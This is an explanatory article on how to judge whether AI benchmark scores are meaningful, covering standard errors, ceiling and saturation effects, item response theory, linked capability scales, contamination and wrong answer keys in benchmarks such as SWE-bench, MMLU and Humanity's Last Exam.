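# Ceilings, criteria that cannot fail, judge noise and contamination: how to tell whether an AI evaluation score means anything

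## What an evaluation score claims, and how to test the test

An AI evaluation, or eval, gives a model tasks, grades what it does and reports a score. A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many groups use to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to follow progress. The scores also inform safety decisions. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a programming benchmark that the company uses to track how far its models can act on their own, as part of its policy on severe risks.

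A precise score can still carry almost no information about the model. The best models may all score near the top of the scale, so the test no longer distinguishes them. A grading condition may be so loose that no answer fails it. The grader may mark the same answer differently on a second reading. Or the model's training data may have included the questions and their answers. A score of 80% looks the same with or without these faults. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, notes that people treat scores as compact summaries of ability, although researchers have properly validated few benchmarks, if any.

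### The parts of a score

The score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, is a convenient one to examine. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tasks were chosen. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. They kept the changes that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also touched the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

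Each task is an item. The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. Its response is a patch, a file that lists edits to the code. The grader is an ordinary program that applies the patch and runs tests the model never sees. Each test is a criterion, one condition that the response must meet. Some tests fail on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed (the benchmark labels them FAIL_TO_PASS). Others already pass and should keep passing (PASS_TO_PASS), which guards against a patch that fixes one bug but causes another. An average item has about 121 tests, nine of them FAIL_TO_PASS.

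One item comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The bug report shows that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls kernS on exactly that text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1).

A patch must pass all the tests to count. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out, the official procedure counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch all as failures. Each item therefore scores 0 or 1, and the benchmark score is the pass rate, the average across items. Most published scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items that OpenAI released in 2024 after 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original items for unfair tests and vague descriptions. A model that resolves 400 of the 500 scores 80%.

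### Three claims that people read off a score

The simplest claim is about an absolute level, such as that this model resolves four in five bugs of this kind. Any error that consistently raises or lowers the score makes that claim false. If the tests wrongly accept bad patches on 25 of the 500 items, the model that scored 80% resolves only 75%.

A comparison between two models is a different claim, and often a more useful one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that a single score usually has no inherent meaning and is mainly useful beside the scores of other models. A comparison can remain valid despite faults that would invalidate an absolute score. If the 25 lenient items raise both models' scores equally, the gap between them doesn't change. The comparison becomes unreliable when a fault affects the models unequally, for instance because only one has trained on the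 items, or when the gap is smaller than the noise.

The third kind of claim is that a model cannot do something, or cannot do it well enough to be dangerous. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. Lenient grading does little harm to such a claim, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. The greater risk is a test setup that makes the model look less capable. OpenAI notes that on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of easier items, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold (the software around a model that finds files for it and runs its code) and 28.3% with a better one called CodeR. Someone who saw only the lower score could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 was nearly useless at repairing software.

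An evaluation can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA explains in its textbook chapter *Limitations*. It can support the weaker claim that the model's success rate is below some threshold, and *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* works out tests for that claim. Ruling out a low success rate takes many attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred tries would still fail 50 times in a row about 61% of the time, and it takes 299 tries to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%.

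### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. Validity is how well the number reflects the ability or behaviour it is supposed to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the difference with a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but always wrong, because it always reads two degrees too high.

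Some SWE-bench items failed correct solutions. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the bug report describes an option called "copy" that has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a warning in the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the model cannot read. A programmer who made the option work without using that wording would fail the test every time.

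The opposite case is an evaluation with ten flawless items, each with a real bug, a clear report, and tests that accept every correct fix and no others. The score is unbiased, but a model that resolves 80% of such bugs in the long run will often score anywhere from six to ten out of ten, depending on which ten it gets. Stanford AIMS Lab calls reliability necessary for validity, which is right for a single score. The ten-item evaluation is valid only in the sense that its average over many fresh sets of ten would converge on the true rate.

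Evidence of reliability is much easier to collect than evidence of validity, but it cannot replace it. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) reports a small trial in which an AI judge, a language model used as a grader, scored treatment plans for 19 rheumatology cases twice. The intraclass correlations between runs were 0.83 and 0.77 for its two kinds of score, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. As the paper stresses, this agreement does not show whether the scores track good treatment or harm to patients.

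An evaluation can be invalid because of its tasks or its grading. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. Task validity means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the model completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

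Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark's validity depends on the claim its score has to support, and that broader claims need stronger evidence (cited in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, 2026). A score on SWE-bench Verified might be good evidence about bug fixes in well-maintained Python projects but rather poor evidence about software engineering in general.

### The standard error of a pass rate

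The luck of the draw in the ten-item example has a simple measure. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value it would settle on with unlimited data. For a pass rate p on n items, each scored 0 or 1, Miller gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.16 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, so a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified suggests a true value of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, has only 164 items, so the same score there has a standard error of 3.1 points. With ten items, the standard error would be nearly 13 points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many items.

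The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws from a much larger pool of possible questions, and it accounts only for chance. A test that rejects correct fixes, or a model that has memorised the answers, changes the score, but the standard error doesn't reflect either problem. The formula also fails at the ends of the scale. A model with no successes gets a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to fail every time. Claims that rule out an ability therefore need the number of consecutive failures given above.

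### What would the number have been if the claim were false?

The main way to check an evaluation is to ask whether the score would have been different if the claim were false. Suppose a score of 80% is offered as evidence that a model can repair unfamiliar software. A model that could not do this but had memorised the fixes might also have scored 80%, so the score alone is weak evidence for the claim. GPT-4's low score is likewise weak evidence that it cannot repair software, because that claim was false and GPT-4 still scored 2.7% with the early scaffold.

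The idea comes from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, who built on Karl Popper's work. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. If the result was practically guaranteed whether or not the claim is true, she calls it "bad evidence, no test".

Mayo's example also suggests a method. Three scales show that a traveller has gained about four pounds. Before trusting them, the traveller weighs three one-pound books, and every scale shows three pounds. If the scales are right about objects of known weight, they are unlikely to be wrong only when the weight is unknown.

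Evaluations need to be tested on subjects whose right score is known in advance, partly because the traditional check, whether a new instrument agrees with an established one, is unreliable here. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* observes that hardly any benchmark has been validated, so the established one may be invalid too. Four such subjects are practical for routine use.

| Subject | Right result | What a wrong result exposes |
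|---|---|---|
| A null agent, which does nothing or returns an empty answer | About zero | Criteria that cannot fail |
| A reference solution, an answer known to be correct | Full marks | Wrong answer keys, impossible items, tests that are too strict |
| The same response, graded twice | No difference | A grader that disagrees with itself |
| A model on items it has seen and on fresh items of equal difficulty | Equal scores | Contamination, the model's exposure to test material |

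A null agent, which does nothing, should score about zero. Jimenez and colleagues ensured this in SWE-bench by keeping only items in which at least one test fails on the unrepaired code, so an empty patch scores zero. Other benchmarks lack this protection. Zhu and colleagues found that a null agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guesser should score 25% rather than zero.

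The same filtering step covers the reference solution, since the maintainers' own fix had to turn a failing test into a passing one. The fix passed on the builders' computers but may not pass elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified items that it has validated on its own machines. A deeper weakness is that the maintainers wrote the tests to go with that particular fix, so it was always likely to pass. The scikit-learn item's tests pass its reference solution but fail other correct ones. A second correct solution, written by a programmer who has not seen the tests, is a much harder check.

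To check a grader's consistency, the same saved response is graded twice. Generating a new response would mix the grader's inconsistency with the model's. Unit tests normally give the same result both times, except for "flaky" tests, whose results vary even when the code hasn't changed. This consistency can't be assumed for an AI judge, so it has to be measured.

Exposed and fresh items are the hardest pair to arrange, because they must be shown to be equally difficult. Jimenez and colleagues tried an early version in 2023, splitting their items by whether the fix dated from before or after the start of that year. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older items and 4.23% of the newer ones, while ChatGPT-3.5 rose from 0.49% to 0.77%. GPT-4, which they ran on only a quarter of the items, fell from 1.96% to zero. They found the overall pattern reassuring, but at such low pass rates a handful of items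 decides the outcome, and the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory.

None of the four checks detects a ceiling. On a benchmark of 500 single-digit additions, the null agent would get zero, the answer key would get full marks, regrading would change nothing, and fresh sums would be as easy as familiar ones, yet every current model would score 100%. Detecting a ceiling requires running models that other evidence has already shown to be strong and weak, and checking whether their scores differ. A saturation index can measure the difference.

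The reason is the same p(1 − p) that appears in the standard error. In the statistical model that Stanford AIMS Lab uses, it is also the amount of information an item gives about a model's ability. It is greatest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing, and falls to about 0.01 when the model passes 99% of the time, so an item that easy gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one the model passes half the time. The standard error also shrinks near the top, to 0.4 points for a score of 99% on 500 items. This makes a saturated benchmark look unusually precise, but the gaps between models shrink faster than the standard error does.

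## Ceilings: when a benchmark no longer separates the best models

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to show differences among the people who do best on it. The term comes from educational and psychological testing. If half the students in a class score 100% on an exam, the exam may still show that they have learned the material, but it can't rank them. The opposite is a floor effect, which would occur if preschool children took an intelligence test written for adults. Most would score near the bottom, even though their abilities differ a good deal.

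Both effects also hide change. A school that tries a new teaching method on students who already score 100% will see no improvement in their scores, however good the method is. Similarly, an AI developer could wrongly conclude that two training methods are equally good if the resulting models both score close to 100% on the benchmark used to compare them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of benchmarks that are too hard or too easy to separate two models. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both score very high on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

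### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest level the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated.

Five models that all score between 40% and 41% are far below the ceiling. The benchmark may be too noisy to show how they differ, or the models may share a weakness that a new training method will fix. Stagnation can therefore end without any change to the test. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models clustered below the ceiling until a technical breakthrough separated them again.

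A benchmark can still separate models that score above human level. Suppose that people average 85% on a 500-item benchmark and two models score 86% and 95%. The gap between the models is almost five times its standard error, so the benchmark still ranks them clearly. Models' scores can also bunch together far below human level. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no reliable human score.

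If the best models all score near the top of a valid benchmark, they have probably mastered the task. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst when a benchmark has known faults, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been settled.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the spread of the top scores with the noise in them. They use the five best scores on a leaderboard, from s₁ (the highest) to s₅, because using fewer models would make the result unstable and using more would mix current models with outdated ones.

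Next they choose a test size. The ordinary standard error uses the number of items, n, but benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. On the largest ones, even a trivial gap would be many standard errors wide. To dampen this, the researchers use an effective size, which by default is the square root of n:

n_eff = n^0.5

The standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores is then

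SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised gap, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE. The last step turns R into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap between their scores is one standard error, and to 0.02 when it is two. The researchers call an index below 0.01 "very low", from 0.01 up to 0.3 "low", from 0.3 up to 0.7 "moderate", from 0.7 up to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or more "very high".

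For example, the best model on a 500-item benchmark might score 81% and the fifth-best 77%. The effective size is √500, or about 22.4, so the standard error is √((0.1539 + 0.1771)/22.4), or 12.2 percentage points. Dividing the four-point gap by the standard error gives an R of 0.33 and an index of about 0.90, just inside the "high" band.

With all 500 items in the formula, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and R rises to 1.55. The index drops to about 0.09, or "low", although the models, test and scores have not changed.

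### What predicts saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them drawn from the evaluation reports of major AI developers. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and whether its test data is public. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60, and very high for 14 of those. These counts date from roughly the time of GPT-5 and could have moved either way since, because models reach ceilings while stagnant benchmarks sometimes begin to separate models again.

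In a regression that considered the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. The effect of age looks modest on its own. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation once the researchers controlled for age.

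Several supposed safeguards made no reliable difference:

- **Private test sets.** Keeping the questions secret should stop models from training on them, but private and public benchmarks had similar levels of saturation. Only four of the 60 were private, however. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could lie anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore gives no good evidence that secrecy helps, and hardly any that it doesn't.
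- **Open-ended answers.** The comparison here is much better balanced, with 31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 that use fixed choices, of similar ages. The researchers found no meaningful difference.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the gap.

The evidence on expert curation is mixed. The paper's abstract says it makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation, and expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. But benchmarks with different types of curation also differed significantly in age, and the paper says that age remains a confounding factor. Expert-written questions may also last longer simply because they are harder.

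### How far to trust the index

The index uses the best score so far in place of the highest achievable score, so five models at 40% can produce the same value as five at 99%. In the paper's own examples, the top five models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, a mixed benchmark that its makers update regularly, the top models scored only about 79%, but their scores were so close together that the index was 0.99. LiveBench therefore ranks as more saturated than MATH-500, despite having some 20 points of apparent room. The researchers recognise that LiveBench has probably stagnated, but they had to look at the scores to see this. Reports of the index should include the top score and, ideally, an estimate of the highest score that the answer key allows.

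The finding about test size follows partly from how the index is defined. A larger n shrinks the standard error, which raises R and lowers the index. The same scores of 81% and 77% on a benchmark of 10,000 items would give 0.62 instead of 0.90. Larger benchmarks would therefore tend to look less saturated even if they were no better at spreading out the scores. A cleaner test would leave size out of the index and check whether larger benchmarks were still less saturated.

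The choice of exponent matters even more. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of n with the full n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. They reply that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring band and that the order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. That is a fair defence of claims about order, such as the claim that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, but not of the headline count of 29, which depends on where each value falls. Using the full n lowers every index value that was below 1, so the count could only shrink. A 500-item benchmark would remain "high" only if its index under the default setting were above 0.98.

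Leaderboards often mix results from different prompts and software, so some extra allowance for noise is reasonable. But there is no particular reason for that noise to make 500 items only as informative as 22.

The labels are also loose, because many benchmarks labelled "low" fail to separate the first model from the fifth. The paper's test counts two scores as statistically alike if R is 1.96 or less, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22. The researchers conclude that it still discriminates strongly. Their default calculation doesn't support this, but a calculation using all 2,500 questions does, because the 11.4-point gap is then nearly nine standard errors wide.

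### Why the top of the scale is expensive

One obvious response to saturation is to add more items. Suppose two models score about 95%, and the aim is to detect a gap of one percentage point. If the two scores are independent, the gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / n) = 0.01

This gives n ≈ 3,650 items, more than seven times the size of SWE-bench Verified. Even then, a true gap of one point would pass the threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance requires roughly 7,500 items. Comparing the models question by question on the same items usually requires fewer.

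A one-point gap takes even more items to detect in the middle of the scale, about 19,200 at 50% accuracy, because scores are noisiest there. Strong models are still hard to separate because the same difference in ability produces a much smaller gap near the top.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, describes how this happens. It places test-takers and items on a single scale. A test-taker has an ability θ, and an item has a difficulty b and a slope a. The probability of a correct answer is

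p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This item curve is S-shaped when plotted against ability. It passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty and flattens towards 0% and 100%. An item with a steep slope separates test-takers sharply, but only over a narrow range of ability.

The table compares two models whose abilities differ by 0.2 units, on items of equal difficulty with a slope of 1. The last column uses the same threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

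| Score of the weaker model | Score of the stronger model | Items needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | about 770 |
| 80% | 83.0% | about 1,280 |
| 95% | 95.9% | about 4,430 |
| 99% | 99.2% | about 21,400 |

An item's information about ability can also be derived from the item curve. The slope of the curve at any point is a × p(1 − p), and the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance, or a²p(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

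The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. On 500 items with a slope of 1, the standard error is about 0.09 units for a model that passes half the items and 0.45 for a model that passes 99% of them. The ability estimate is therefore five times less precise for the stronger model, even though the standard error of its score is five times smaller.

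### Harder items

Replacing easy items usually takes much less work than adding thousands more of them. The best items for comparing two models are those that each model passes about half the time. Benchmark makers often try to get closer to this by keeping only their hardest questions. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results on a "hard subset" of CritPt v2, a test of physics reasoning. The company was also adding harder tasks to its robotics evaluation, on which the three models it names scored 79, 78 and 75.

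Harder items can leave weaker models scoring near zero. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a benchmark based on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the base difficulty, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. At the hardest setting it wins 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, while the other models tested win almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85% at that setting, so the top models have room to improve, but the results there are little help in comparing the weaker ones. A benchmark that has to rank both strong and weak models needs items at several levels of difficulty.

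Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. The evaluation group METR grades tasks by how long they take humans, and a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with 50% probability. METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but increased steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

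Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure, even with longer tasks.

### Scales that link many benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole range from GPT-2 to the models of 2026. Linked scales combine benchmarks of very different difficulty, so that some part of the scale is informative about each model. Ho and colleagues apply the S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

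score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. They fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Benchmarks with no models in common can still be compared through other benchmarks that share models with both. For example, if one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium one and a hard one, their results on the medium benchmark make all three comparable.

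The scores cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

On that scale, o1 has a capability of 2.28 and o3 has 2.51. The formula predicts scores of 91% and 92% on WinoGrande, which are almost impossible to distinguish. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.4 and slope 4, it predicts 38% and 61%, so linking the two benchmarks preserves the difference between the models.

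The method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group keeps up to date. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported scores of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* calls the index "saturation-proof", but that is true only while someone keeps adding benchmarks that the best models find hard. If every benchmark in the collection were saturated, the top models would all score near the ceiling on each one, and combining the results would not separate them. Epoch AI's indices for particular fields partly address this by requiring a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. Few models do well on new, very hard benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues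 think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

The leading models can also score too close together on the linked scale to be ranked with confidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost seven points wide, while the five leading models in October 2026 were within three points of one another. Epoch has since changed its statistical method. According to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. These comparisons matter because two models' errors can be related, so overlapping intervals do not prove that the models are equal.

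Reporting a single number also assumes that ability has only one dimension. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. (Both overall values were higher by the October newsletter. Epoch refits the whole scale as results arrive, so a model's value can change even without new data about that model.) The assumption is even less plausible when models are compared with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so they have no single place on a shared scale of difficulty. It gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

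Sources also disagree about what distances on the scale mean. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, much as they do for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same gain as going from 115 to 130. The objection is strong because stretching the upper part of the scale and reshaping the curves to match would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the data alone cannot show that the steps are equal. The order of the models is more reliable, at least where the gaps are large.

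A high position on the index also does not mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

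## Wrong answer keys and what a near-perfect score can support

The highest score that a benchmark allows is often below 100%. Some items have a wrong answer in the key, so a test-taker who gives the right one gets no credit. Others are impossible, for instance because the question refers to a missing diagram or because a hidden test demands something that the task never mentions. The effective ceiling is the highest score that a capable and honest test-taker could expect, given the items, the key and the grader as they stand. If a fraction ε of the items are bad, and such a test-taker still earns credit on a fraction g of those, the ceiling is

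C = (1 − ε) + gε

The value of g is 0 on a question with a plainly wrong key and 0.25 on a four-option question that gives no basis for an answer. If 6% of the items are bad, the ceiling is therefore 94% in the first case and 95.5% in the second.

Suppose that a 500-item benchmark has 30 wrong keys, and that two models score 92% and 94% on it.

| | Valid items right (of 470) | Wrong keys matched (of 30) | Score | Accuracy on valid items |
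|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 460 | 0 | 92% | 97.9% |
| Model B | 446 | 24 | 94% | 94.9% |

Model B scores higher, although it makes 24 mistakes on the valid items and model A makes only ten. Readers can't tell this from the totals alone. A score of 92% could mean any accuracy from 91.5% to 97.9% on the valid items, and a score of 94% could mean anything from 93.6% to 100%. Both ranges would be just as wide on a larger benchmark with the same share of bad items.

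The same 30 items could not reverse the order of two models that score 40% and 60%. Near the top of the scale, bad items can outnumber the models' real mistakes.

### How researchers find the errors

The most direct method is to have experts reread the questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was then a standard general test for language models. They checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key matched it. The 5,700 annotated questions are called MMLU-Redux.

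"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. Some errors arose because someone cut a question from five options to four and deleted the right answer.

Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first once they dropped the faulty questions. But the earlier ranks, some as low as 56th, evidently come from a long public leaderboard, while the later ones cover only ten models. The later ranks are also based on only about 43 valid questions. Four models tied for first, and about three questions separated the best of the ten from the worst.

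Other changes cannot result from the cleaning. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, which cleaning could cause only if at least 84% of the questions in that subject were bad. The error rates are much better evidence than the rankings.

Rereading every question is slow, so Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, had several leading models answer each question, then inspected by hand only the questions where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks this way and called the results platinum benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

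A check of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, found 26 unusable questions and one wrong answer key. One unusable question starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". Removing the unusable questions and correcting the key reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent mistakes came from the benchmark.

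GSM8K-Platinum extends the clean-up to more of the benchmark. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSM8K-Platinum marks 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top on the cleaned ones.

This kind of search misses a wrong key when every model's answer matches it, because nobody inspects the question. The clean-up therefore tends to remove errors that lowered the models' scores and miss errors that raised them. For this reason, Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound.

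Truong and colleagues look for statistical oddities instead. Strong models should answer a sound question correctly more often than weak ones, so results on it should correlate positively with results on the other questions. On each of nine benchmarks, experts read the 50 questions that departed furthest from this pattern and found that up to 84% of them were faulty. The method found 16 bad GSM8K questions that the earlier clean-up had missed.

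Some of the faults were in the grading software. One GSM8K question asks for a price in dollars, and the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a separate check of 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grading software. The same questions can therefore have a different effective ceiling under different grading software.

The statistical search can miss a wrong key. If the strong models have memorised the key and the weak ones haven't, the item will seem to distinguish strong models from weak ones very well.

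### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answer keys. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions. Its creators accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Questions with wrong keys can pass this filter because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

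More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt was a different question, that 4% had wrong answer keys, and that no model gave the answer in a wrong key. All 2,800 questions with wrong keys would pass, making up about 22% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then narrowed the pool, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

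In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used its literature-search agent and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published papers contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse criticised one question that asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

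The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disputed about 18% of the answers when several reviewers assessed each question, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. The organisers estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark from a sample of 200 questions.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an error. The organisers point out that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper confirming an answer the others doubted, which is a good reason to use several reviewers. They also defend questions based on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders often cannot verify. An answer that no independent expert can confirm may be right, but it is a poor standard for grading. Ignoring lucky guesses, the effective ceiling in these subjects is about 70%, 75% or 82%, depending on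 the rule for what counts as an error.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, later reviewed all 2,500 questions using expert reviews and repeated attempts by several models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the written explanation, which isn't used in grading. The last two columns below cover only text questions whose wording or answer key changed.

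| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
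| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model's score rose, and the overall ranking stayed the same. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The overall gains are about a quarter as large as the gains on the changed questions, which implies that the team altered the wording or key of roughly a quarter of the text questions. That share is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but it includes repairs to garbled notation as well as to wrong answers.

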